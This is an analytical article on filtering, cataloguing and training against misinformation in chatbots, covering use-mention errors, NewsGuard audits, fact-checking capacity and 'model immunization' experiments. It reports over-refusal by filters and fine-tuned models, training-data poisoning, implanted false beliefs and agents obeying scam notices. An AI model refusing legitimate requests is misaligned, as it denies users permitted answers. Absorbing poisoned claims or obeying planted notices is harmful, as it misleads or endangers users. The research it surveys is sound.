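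Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested how well automatic systems distinguish use from mention. For misinformation, they paired false social media posts with replies correcting them, and the systems had to label each text as misinformation or not. Across these pairs and similar ones for hate speech, the longest run of words shared by a reply and the original post averaged 3.4 words.

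| System | Corrections labelled misinformation | Misinformation missed |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on fake news | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 8% |

The fake-news classifier labelled almost everything misinformation, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it can identify misinformation. GPT-4 did much better, but it was more likely to mislabel corrections about Covid vaccines that contained words such as "mRNA" or "gene therapy", and those that contained "please". It was less likely to mislabel corrections that contained strong words such as "fake" or "lying". A filter with this weakness would stop more of the polite, factual corrections that a chatbot normally writes. GPT-4 also mislabelled 25% of the corrections that contained quotation marks, compared with 10% of the others.

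Confusing use with mention seems to cause many of these errors. When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately whether each reply used or mentioned the harmful language, it often answered incorrectly. It also wrongly called 16% of the replies it got wrong on that question misinformation or hate speech, compared with 5% of those it got right.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some examples, and told it to reason step by step. The share of corrections it labelled misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%, while the share of misinformation it caught fell slightly, from 92.0% to 89.6%. The models tested were the leading ones of 2024, and current ones probably do better. A same-claim classifier's task is also easier, because it can compare the answer with a specific catalogue entry.

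But even a filter with a small error rate can stop more corrections than false answers, because a well-trained model corrects a popular myth far more often than it repeats it. Suppose 1,000 answers mention the claim about tea, and 980 correct it while 20 endorse it. With GPT-4's original error rates, a filter would stop 18 false answers and 100 corrections, so fewer than one in six of the stopped answers would be false. With the improved instructions, it would stop 18 false answers and 41 corrections, so about 30% of the stopped answers would be false.

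These mistakes would also mainly affect users who need the correction. Someone who asks whether cold tea cures colour blindness would get an error message instead of the model's clear "no", and might conclude that the subject is controversial or that the company is hiding something. Historians, teachers and fact-checkers would lose answers too, since their work often involves discussing false claims. Training can cause a similar problem without a filter if a model learns to refuse harmless questions that resemble the falsehoods in its training data.

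People who want to spread a falsehood can exploit exceptions for mentions. Gligorić and colleagues warn that harmful content could take the form of a correction. "Doctors don't want you to know that cold tea cures colour blindness" doesn't attribute the claim to anyone and should be easy to classify. "Many patients report that cold tea cured their colour blindness" is harder, because it may accurately describe what patients report and still leave readers with a false belief.

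If a catalogue pairs every falsehood with a correction, the operator can run all the corrections through the filter before using it and count how many it stops. Every correction it stops is a false positive, and the test requires no extra writing or labelling. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because real answers will be longer and more varied than the catalogue's corrections.

### When a faulty update reaches everyone at once

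Most false positives affect a few users at a time, but a mistake in an update to the list can affect every user within minutes. One such mistake affected customers of the antivirus company McAfee on 21 April 2010. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the American government's computer security team, explains that a new set of signatures identified svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as malicious on computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3. The antivirus software quarantined the file, and according to Microsoft (2010), the computers then restarted repeatedly or crashed.

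The cause was that McAfee's signature for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a also matched the healthy file. 404 Tech Support, relaying McAfee's explanation to its customers, adds that an engineer had altered the company's test environment for a particular customer and nobody had changed it back. This change hid the problem on Service Pack 3, so McAfee released the update without noticing. McAfee soon issued a correction, but DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* points out that the tool that had spread the signature across company networks could not undo the damage, because the affected computers had lost their network connection.

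Behavioural detection still carries the risk of a bad update. On 19 July 2024, new behavioural detection rules from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The rules were meant to detect misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the definition of this type of rule, which had 21 fields, while the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never needed the missing value. When one of the new rules checked that field, the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

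McAfee's software classified a healthy program as malicious, while CrowdStrike's failed before it could classify anything. Both companies had tested their products under conditions that hid the faults. CrowdStrike's automated tests of the new rule type used 12 cases, all of which accepted any value in the 21st field.

The operator of a filter for falsehoods can recover from a bad entry more easily. ChatGPT's filter ran on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI could unblock "David Mayer" for everyone without access to users' computers. But until an operator notices a bad entry, it affects every user who raises the subject. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups only if no problems appear. An operator can do the same with new blocklist entries.

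The operator can also test each entry on answers that people have already checked and approved. If an entry matches none of n randomly chosen good answers, the operator can be about 95% confident that it stops fewer than 3/n of all good answers. With 10,000 answers, that limit is 0.03%, so a service that gives a million good answers a day could still lose up to 300 of them to a single entry. A random sample may also contain hardly any answers about the entry's subject, so the operator should add some, including corrections of the claim and, if the entry contains a name, answers about other people who share it.

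## What does it cost to keep a list of falsehoods current?

Testing new entries is only a small part of running a blocklist. Someone has to notice a false claim, establish that it is false and write the entry. The operator then has to send the entry to every system that uses the list, and remove it if the facts change. Every step needs human judgement, though machines can help with each.

| Step | What machines can do | What people decide |
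|---|---|---|
| Notice | scan news and social media for claims | which claims are worth checking |
| Verify | find documents and earlier fact-checks | whether the evidence settles the question |
| Write | collect examples and new wordings | exactly which claim the entry covers |
| Distribute | send updates to every filter | which products should use the entry |
| Retire | flag entries that are due for review | whether the claim is still false |

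### From a rumour to an entry

AI tools help fact-checkers most by finding claims to check. During the 2024 British election campaign, AI tools at the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) analysed over 136 million words of articles, transcripts and social media posts. The charity produced about 217 verdicts, or roughly one for every 630,000 words.

People still choose which claims to check, partly by how much harm a claim could do. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes asking whether believing the claim would give people a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether they are able and motivated to act on it. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. One believer attacked the Washington restaurant in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, while a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands. Fact-checkers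 on three continents have tried this method since 2024, but Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that getting different people to apply it consistently is hard. Two organisations could therefore compile different lists from the same rumours.

Fact-checkers also prefer claims they can disprove. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated Twitter rumours about the 2022 American midterm elections. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about obstacles to voting. The researchers suggest that first-person accounts are harder to disprove. How fast a rumour spread on its first day had little effect on whether fact-checkers covered it. A list built from fact-checks may therefore leave out claims that a model often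 repeats.

Verification is harder to automate. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, language models that relied on their built-in knowledge scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which averages performance across the possible verdicts and has a perfect score of 1. More reasoning added 0.06, while high-quality evidence selected for the models helped more. Newer models may well score higher, but they also need evidence, and for a new rumour someone may first have to phone a witness or obtain a document.

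NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites, sells a catalogue of false claims. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process* explains that the company's analysts monitor the news sources that account for 95% of online engagement, along with state media and known publishers of falsehoods. The database labels a claim "Claim Under Review" while the analysts look for evidence. Several editors, including the company's co-chief executives, then review the analyst's report. The claim enters the catalogue only if the evidence shows it is clearly false.

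Besides the false sentence and a correction, an entry includes links to examples, excerpts, search terms, hashtags, the claim's origin and start date, the places where it has spread and an assessment of the risk of harm. Analysts add variants as they find them. They might start an entry for the tea claim with one video and later add a hashtag and the wording about telling red from green. These examples help a matcher recognize wordings that people have already used.

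AI companies can license the catalogue as a continuously updated data feed. According to NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints*, they can use it to check a model's answers or the material a chatbot retrieves before it answers. Checking retrieved material matters because a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a rumour that started after its training. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* also offers red-teaming, in which analysts try to make a model repeat false claims.

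Publishing a fact-check on a website is a less reliable way to get a correction to a model. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that multiple models had given it misinformation about false claims and fake content both before and after it wrote about them.

NewsGuard's description of its process covers new variants of a claim but includes no step for retiring an entry. Some entries soon need retiring. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives the example of a claim about infection rates, which may be wrong today and correct next week.

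The work of reviewing old entries grows with the list. Suppose a team adds ten entries a week and spends six hours on each, or 3,120 hours a year. If it also reviews every entry twice a year, at 15 minutes per review, the first year's 520 entries take 260 hours a year to review. After ten years, reviewing 5,200 entries takes 2,600 hours a year, almost as much time as adding new ones. The team could save most of the review time by giving each entry its own review date, perhaps a week away for infection rates and several years away for a medieval battle.

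### Who decides when the facts are disputed?

NewsGuard's requirement that a claim be clearly false keeps many disputed claims out of the catalogue. A filter that uses the catalogue will let those claims through, which is reasonable because some of them may turn out to be true. But the requirement doesn't settle who should judge whether a claim is clearly false.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, accused NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the agency's demand for its documents was unconstitutional. The FTC closed its investigation in April after three large advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using such ratings to decide where to buy ads, according to The Washington Times (2026). NewsGuard continued its case.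 A judge denied a preliminary injunction, and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that NewsGuard appealed immediately.

That dispute is mainly about ratings of news websites, but an AI company that uses NewsGuard's catalogue to block answers could face the same accusation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* argues that no chatbot can give political answers that everyone will accept as neutral, because the American left and right increasingly disagree about basic facts.

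Another approach is to require agreement between people with different views. On the social network X, volunteers write *Community Notes* on misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people with differing perspectives rate it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on Covid vaccines to be accurate. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites findings that only 11% of submitted notes ever appear, after an average of 15.5 hours. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health posts never received enough ratings for a verdict. A catalogue with the same rule would probably contain few errors but omit most proposed claims. X has allowed AI note writers since July 2025, but writing notes faster doesn't make raters agree on them.

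### NewsGuard's audits of chatbots

For each chatbot audit, NewsGuard selects ten false claims from its catalogue and writes three prompts about each: a neutral question, a prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt meant to elicit misinformation. Each chatbot therefore gives 30 answers. NewsGuard counts an answer as false if it repeats the claim, either confidently or with only a warning to be cautious. It classifies the other answers as *debunks*, which refute the claim, or *non-responses*.

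| Audit | False claim | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase between the two Augusts to chatbots starting to search the web and no longer declining to answer. But the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. In August 2024, chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, so false claims made up 18/69, or 26%, of their answers. A year later the figure was 35%. Chatbots did become less reliable when they answered, but by much less than the near-doubling suggests. Even this comparison may overstate the change, since the older chatbots may have declined the hardest questions.

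Ten claims are also a very small sample. The false-claim rate fell by 8 percentage points from June to July 2025, then rose by 15 in August. That one-month rise was almost as large as the change over the whole year. NewsGuard linked June's high rate to a surge of breaking news. Testing more chatbots hardly makes the rate more reliable, because they are all tested on the same ten claims, and one unusually convincing rumour can mislead several of them.

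Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. According to Axios, the rate for Google's Gemini rose from 7% to 17% in a year, or from two false answers to five. If a chatbot's true rate were 35% and its answers were independent, 95% of such audits would give results between about 18% and 52%.

The rate across 11 chatbots was more than 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary gives no rate.

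NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the catalogue to AI companies as protection against the failures it measures, and it has launched its own AI news product, as ABC 17 News reports. This is a reason to look for tests in which someone else judges the answers, though it doesn't make the audits wrong.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, by the American public radio network NPR, describes one such test from July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and helped write two questions about each. NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. Six popular chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, even though NPR counted muddled answers as failures.

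The NPR test was easier in some ways. It had no prompts designed to produce misinformation, and it left out less popular chatbots such as Inflection's Pi, which gave false answers to 57% of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2025. NPR's result also matches the 75% that NewsGuard found in July 2025, so the two sets of tests don't clearly conflict.

Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and did not represent normal use. The objection is fair if either organisation's figures are read as the share of all answers that are false. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) used questions about emerging news instead of a catalogue of falsehoods. It found that accuracy differed widely between regions and that the six chatbots it tested did badly when the prompts were imperfect.

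### Fewer fact-checkers, and fact-checks that come late

Most operators couldn't afford to investigate every rumour themselves, so they depend on other people's fact-checks. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the American part of a programme that paid fact-checkers to assess posts on Facebook and Instagram. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the world's total, were then taking part in the programme (Ryan, 2025, *2025 census*).

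The programme continued in other countries, but its average share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations. In the survey, 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff. Only 2.9% had made a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, so licensing has not replaced the lost income.

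Fact-checkers' output has declined modestly so far. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. More than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and 10 started. Fact-checkers who use ClaimReview, a common tagging system, published about 38,000 articles in the first five months of 2025, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. That is still about 250 a day, although some cover the same claims.

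Speed is a bigger problem for claims in the news. Wack and colleagues found fact-checks for only 47% of the election rumours, which accounted for 52% of the posts. The median first fact-check appeared four days after the rumour, and 32% took more than a week. By the time of a typical first fact-check, people had already published 79% of the posts. If a chatbot repeated rumours on the same schedule, a list compiled from these fact-checks could block at most

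0.52 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 11%

of the repetitions. The real share could be higher, because people may ask a chatbot about a rumour long after others have stopped posting about it.

An older study, *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021), found a more favourable result. On average, claims had received 35% of their online attention when the first fact-check appeared. However, attention is a different measure from posts, and claims about an election may spread and fade faster than others.

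NewsGuard advertises that it flags high-risk claims before any public reporting or fact-check 73% of the time. This figure compares its speed with that of other checkers, but an operator would also need to know how far the claims had spread by the time NewsGuard flagged them.

### Half a million malicious files a day

Security companies deal with far larger numbers. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than in 2024. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each file, checking them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours a day.

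The companies therefore have to automate most of this work. In 2014, the German testing institute AV-TEST was already registering over 390,000 new malicious programs a day, which it examined with its own analysis tools, according to Security Affairs. The number is now over 450,000, including programs that are merely unwanted, and AV-TEST's *Malware* notes that many samples are active only for a short time. Companies have also automated more of the detection of unlisted malware. The security company WatchGuard reported that unique malware detections rose by 171% in one quarter, while detections by its machine-learning product rose by 323%.

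Kaspersky's daily count of malicious files is about 2,000 times the number of fact-checks published each day. This ratio overstates the difference because many malicious files are variants of the same program, whereas one catalogue entry should cover every wording of a claim. NewsGuard's count of more than 42,000 instances of the spread of claims it tracks is more comparable to a count of files.

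An operator can automate the search for new wordings of a listed claim, much as security companies group variants of known malware, but someone still has to determine whether the original claim is false. A sandbox, which security companies use to test suspicious software, can't test a rumour about a ballot count, because the evidence is in the polling station.

### Adding an entry or retraining the model

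Once someone has checked a claim, adding it to a filter is quick. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its search summaries had gotten wrong, those questions no longer produced a summary. Such a repair may miss other wordings of the same question, as happened with Google's summaries about liver tests.

Retraining takes longer. The developer has to prepare examples, train the model, check that its answers on other subjects have not become worse, and release the new version. Most of this work is the same for one false claim as for a thousand, so the cost per claim depends on how many the developer handles at once. Let v be the cost of verifying a claim, a the cost of adding it to the filter, R the cost of one round of retraining and testing, and n the number of claims in that round. Then

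cost per claim with a filter = v + a

cost per claim with retraining = v + R/n

Both methods require verification, the most laborious step. Retraining on listed claims is therefore cheaper than the filter only if the number of claims exceeds the cost of a retraining round divided by the cost of a filter entry. If verifying a claim costs €300, a filter entry €20 and a round of retraining €50,000, a single claim costs €320 with the filter and €50,300 with retraining. The costs are equal at 2,500 claims. A team that verifies ten a week would need almost five years to collect that many, and most of the rumours would be forgotten by then.

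Retraining can be more attractive when it is part of the regular updates that developers make anyway, because R is then only the extra cost of including the false claims. It also adds nothing to the cost of each answer, whereas a filter has to check every one. At a hundredth of a cent per check, a service that gives 100 million answers a month would pay €10,000 a month for filtering. Retraining would be more attractive still if it also made the model less likely to repeat falsehoods that nobody had verified or listed.

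## Does training on listed falsehoods teach a model to reject new ones?

Model immunization uses a catalogue of falsehoods as training data instead of as a filter. Raza and colleagues, who proposed it, accept that no catalogue can contain every falsehood, so the method's value depends on whether models trained to reject listed claims also reject unlisted false ones. In their experiments, training raised the share of unlisted false claims that models rejected from 45.8% to 76.0%. But they don't report how often the models rejected true claims, so the increase could also come from models rejecting more claims of every kind.

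### From a listed claim to a training example

The developer takes claims that fact-checkers have found to be false and pairs each one with a correction. The pairs go into *quarantine*, a separate store with a record of each claim's source and use. This keeps the false claims out of the material from which the model learns facts, and out of any database a chatbot might search for an answer.

*Labelling* explicitly marks every claim as false. The model receives the claim as input, and training makes it more likely to correct the claim or refuse, and less likely to endorse it. For example, if the input is "Cold tea cures colour blindness", the desired answer might be "That is false. No drink cures colour blindness."

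*Dosage* is the share of the training material that consists of false claims and their corrections. Raza and colleagues recommend 5–10% of the *tokens* (the words and word fragments a model processes), spread over the whole training run. The rest is truthful material. They expect a very small dose to have no measurable effect, and too large a dose could teach the model to produce misinformation.

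*Diversity* means the claims should come from many fields and languages, because a model that has seen only health myths may not learn to reject political ones. *Boosters* are later rounds of training on new falsehoods. The paper leaves open how often a model would need them and whether a small update is enough. Each training run in the main experiments took about two hours on one graphics processor, but the models were small. A company would also have to test a commercial model before releasing each update.

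Reinforcement learning from human feedback also discourages falsehoods, but less directly, because people may prefer an answer for being helpful or polite as well as true. Developers can instead delete falsehoods from the training text. A model trained on the cleaned text has not been trained to reject them, so it may still agree when a user brings one up.

### Can a model learn what falsehoods sound like?

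Raza and colleagues expect immunization to generalize because they think false claims share persuasive patterns, which models learn from their training text. Deleting individual claims leaves these patterns in place. The paper lists six patterns, and the table illustrates each with a version of the tea claim and a true statement of the same form.

| Pattern | False statement | True statement of the same form |
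|---|---|---|
| Hedged assertion | Some experts believe that cold tea cures colour blindness. | Some experts believe that the universe will expand forever. |
| False presupposition | When did doctors discover that cold tea cures colour blindness? | When did doctors discover that smoking causes lung cancer? |
| Invented citation | A 2019 trial in Oslo found that cold tea restores colour vision. | A 1953 paper in Nature described DNA as a double helix. |
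| Emotional language | Opticians are HIDING the truth about tea! | Tobacco companies HID the truth about smoking! |
| False balance | Most doctors doubt that tea helps colour vision, but others disagree. | Most physicists accept dark matter, but others disagree. |
| Suggestive timing | Soon after the tea festival, colour blindness became rarer. | Soon after measles vaccination began, measles became rarer. |

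A statement's form alone does not determine whether it is true. A form that is more common in false statements could still be a useful warning sign, but a model also needs to know something about the subject.

The proposal borrows from *psychological inoculation*, which the psychologist William McGuire studied in the 1960s. People who first encounter a weakened form of a persuasive argument may resist the full version better. In *There's a Psychological 'Vaccine' against Misinformation*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden described two kinds of inoculation to Yuhas. Both begin with a warning that someone may try to manipulate you. One then presents a specific falsehood and explains how to refute it. The other explains a manipulative technique, which should help against any claim that uses it. For example, a video by van der Linden's team explains false dichotomies with a Star Wars scene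 in which Anakin Skywalker says that anyone who isn't with him is his enemy.

Immunization trains a model on refutations of specific claims, but it is meant to give the broader protection that comes from learning the techniques behind false claims. The model has to infer what the claims have in common, and it may learn something other than the six patterns.

There is also some evidence that confident clinical prose misleads models more than manipulative language does. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a study in which researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims. They worded each claim neutrally once and with a logical fallacy, such as a slippery slope, ten times. Most fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim, while clinical prose such as a false recommendation in a hospital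 discharge note misled them more. The study tested whether models accept claims from a prompt, so it doesn't rule out that they use persuasive patterns in their own false statements. But a model can also give a wrong birthday in a plain sentence with none of the six patterns.

### Four models and 200 unseen claims

The first version of the paper described a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The researchers trained it to refute 500 false statements, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye. They then tested it on 100 prompts that contained or invited misconceptions and 100 ordinary factual questions. In the paper's example, the original model answered a question about microchips in Covid vaccines with "Some people worry about that, but evidence is limited", while the immunized model answered "No" and called the claim a debunked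 conspiracy theory. Many, but not all, of the test prompts differed from the training claims, so the pilot was not a strict held-out test.

For the larger experiments in the revised version, Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers such as PolitiFact, Health Feedback and Snopes. They mixed these with 30,609 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then trained four openly available models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. The table gives the models' scores on TruthfulQA and the share of 200 held-out false claims that they rejected.

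| Model | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Rejection before | Rejection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2 | 47.6 | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1 | 48.3 | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 55.8 | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7 | 58.2 | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 40.1 | 52.5 | 45.8% | 76.0% |

With 200 claims, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 10 points, so the models clearly rejected more of these claims after training. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.5 points on average. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading models, which probably have less to gain on familiar myths.

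The improvement on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. Snopes has investigated many popular misconceptions, and TruthfulQA asks about the same kind of belief. If some of the training claims correspond to its questions, part of the gain comes from learning those specific claims. Removing the overlapping claims and training again would show how large that part is.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on health claims alone. It then rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 61.8% of political ones and 68.5% of scientific ones. They conclude that the training partly transfers to other fields, but they don't report what percentage of false claims in each field the model rejected before training. If it had rejected 45.8% in every field, the average in the first experiment, training would have added 38 points in health, 16 in politics and 23 in science, which would be substantial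 transfer. But if it had already rejected 60% of the false political claims, training would have added less than 2 points there. Political claims may also be harder to reject, so the lower score in politics doesn't prove that transfer is weak.

The third experiment varied the dose for Mistral-7B.

| Dose | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3 | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5% | 58.2 |
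| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0% | 55.2 |

The 5% dose produces most of the benefit. At 20%, the MMLU score is 3.2 points lower than before training. The paper's text gives the loss as 1.9 points, but that is the difference between the 10% and 20% doses. The 20% dose gave the highest rejection rate but a slightly lower TruthfulQA score than the 10% dose. A growing tendency to reject statements whether or not they are false could produce this pattern, although the drop in TruthfulQA is only about three questions.

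Developers can't easily copy these doses. The researchers recommend a share of tokens, but their 5% matches the share of examples (1,611 of 32,220). If a claim and its correction take up 60 tokens and a question and its answer 20, the claims and corrections make up about 14% of the tokens, but only about 2% if every question also comes with a 150-token passage. The two higher doses also require changing the mix of examples. To reach 20%, a developer with 1,611 claims has to cut the truthful pairs to 6,444, repeat the claims or find more of them. Any of these changes could affect the results separately from the dose.

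### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Suppose the untrained models wrongly rejected 10% of true claims. Their accuracy on an equal mix of true and false claims would then have been about 68%. If training left that error rate at 10%, their accuracy would rise to 83%. If training raised it to 40%, their accuracy would still be only 68%. The models would reject 76.0% of false claims in both cases.

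The training data makes it a serious possibility that the model learned only to answer questions and contradict statements. Raza and colleagues explain that the only claims the model sees are false ones paired with corrections, and that it is not learning to sort true claims from false ones. The truthful examples are all questions with answers. A model that learned to contradict every statement could therefore do well in training and would reject all 200 held-out claims, but it would also reject true statements such as "Paris is the capital of France".

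The higher TruthfulQA scores are some evidence that the models learned more than this, because TruthfulQA consists of questions. But those questions invite misconceptions, so a general habit of denying things could also raise the scores. The researchers warn of over-refusal, giving the example of a model trained on so much health misinformation that it won't discuss vaccines at all.

Psychologists encountered this problem with *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players how people spread fake news. Van der Linden told Yuhas that it improved players' ability to spot unreliable information by about 20 to 25%. An early study of the game asked people to rate 18 false tweets but only 3 true ones. Four teams of students repeated that study with 24 false tweets and 8 true ones (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). In total, 353 people rated the tweets before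 and after playing either *Bad News* or *Tetris*.

Bad News reduced players' belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations, in line with the original study's finding of a reduction. It also reduced their belief in true tweets by nearly as much, 0.51 standard deviations. Graham and colleagues found that playing the game did not significantly change the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a person rates a random true tweet above a random false one, with ties counting half. One of the four teams found a slightly larger effect on false tweets, but the combined results did not show this.

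Other forms of inoculation may work better. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combines 42 studies and finds that inoculation reduced belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and increased belief in real information by 0.20. So inoculation doesn't always lead to general distrust, but checking for it requires a test with enough true items.

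Two studies of language models included legitimate requests. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain, for example, why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which makes no sense because Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen. An earlier study had found that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4 and two related models complied with all 50 such requests.

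Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on 300 such requests, each paired with a clear rejection. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 30% to 99%. The training also carried over to illogical requests about singers, writers and places. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than the experiment with health claims, because the models were also tested before training.

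But one fine-tuned model complied with only 15 of 20 logical requests, and the other with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate, but a service that refused a quarter or more of its legitimate requests would lose many users.

The models in that study had already learned that the two names meant the same drug. Training taught them to use this information instead of going along with the user. The same could happen with a popular myth if the model's training data also included the correct explanation. It can't happen with a rumour that began after the model was trained, or with a birthday that the model never learned. In those cases, a fine-tuned model can only judge the statement by its style, reply that it lacks the information, or guess.

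The other study concerns AI agents, which can take actions such as making payments. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, so a model couldn't succeed by refusing everything. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. In one version of the test, the model first had to rate how credible the message was.

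| Model and test | Attacks obeyed before | Attacks obeyed after | Genuine requests fulfilled before | Genuine requests fulfilled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

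Training on listed examples helped the models resist attacks they had not seen, and they still let most genuine requests through. The protection was much weaker when the model didn't have to rate the message first. For Llama, that weaker effect varied so much between three training runs that it may not be reliable. The training and test used the same set of tools, so the models might do worse with unfamiliar ones. Still, the design avoids the main weakness of the immunization experiments. A developer could also avoid it by adding true statements to the vaccine data, in the same style as the false ones, and training the model to confirm them.

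### Could a model absorb the falsehoods?

Immunization trains a model on false claims labeled as false, and the model might retain a claim but not its label. NYU Langone reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of a medical model's training data with unlabeled misinformation significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Labels may not always prevent such damage, as Mayne and colleagues found with documents that flag a claim as false.

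Raza and colleagues reply that immunization trains the model to reject each claim and penalizes it for endorsing one. They agree that the labels are essential, and write that without clear ones "immunization becomes poison". A model trained on whole documents learns to predict every sentence in them, including the false claims. In immunization, by contrast, the claim can be used only as input, so the model practises writing only the correction. But many corrections repeat the claim, so the model practises writing the claim too.

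Given the high rejection rates, the immunized models probably do not endorse most such claims when asked about them directly, but they might still rely on a claim in other situations. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained a model on documents that describe gravity as weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Kanaan and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in agents without any special training. Depending on the model, agents carried out 27% to 99% of the harmful requests in constructed notices that they had just rated untrustworthy.

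The immunization experiments therefore do not settle the objection. A better test would use tasks where a listed claim is relevant but not stated. For example, the developer could ask a model for everyday advice for people with colour blindness, before and after immunization, and count how often it recommends tea.

Van der Linden and his colleague Yara Kyrychenko have suggested a riskier kind of training, which HealthExec also describes. The developer fine-tunes a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. The two researchers expect the model to be more truthful once the developer instructs it to be helpful instead. This can work only if the model associates the falsehoods with the first instruction and doesn't produce them without it.

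### Changing one fact inside the model

*Knowledge editing* changes a small part of a model so that it gives a new answer about one fact. It could correct a single entry in a catalogue without a full round of fine-tuning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods that work in roughly the same way. In their example, an edit makes a model say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English instead of French.

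The method first finds the place in the model where a change has the most influence on the answer. This is often the point at which the model processes the last piece of the subject's name, here "Darrieux". A vector k enters a layer of the model at that point, and the layer's parameters W turn it into another vector. The method then searches for a vector m that would make the model answer "English". Finally, it looks for a small change Δ to the parameters that makes the following sum as small as possible:

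Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the facts to change + λ · Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ over the facts to keep

The first part makes the model give the new answers, and the second protects its other knowledge. For a fact to keep, m is the vector the layer already produces. The number λ sets the weight of the second part.

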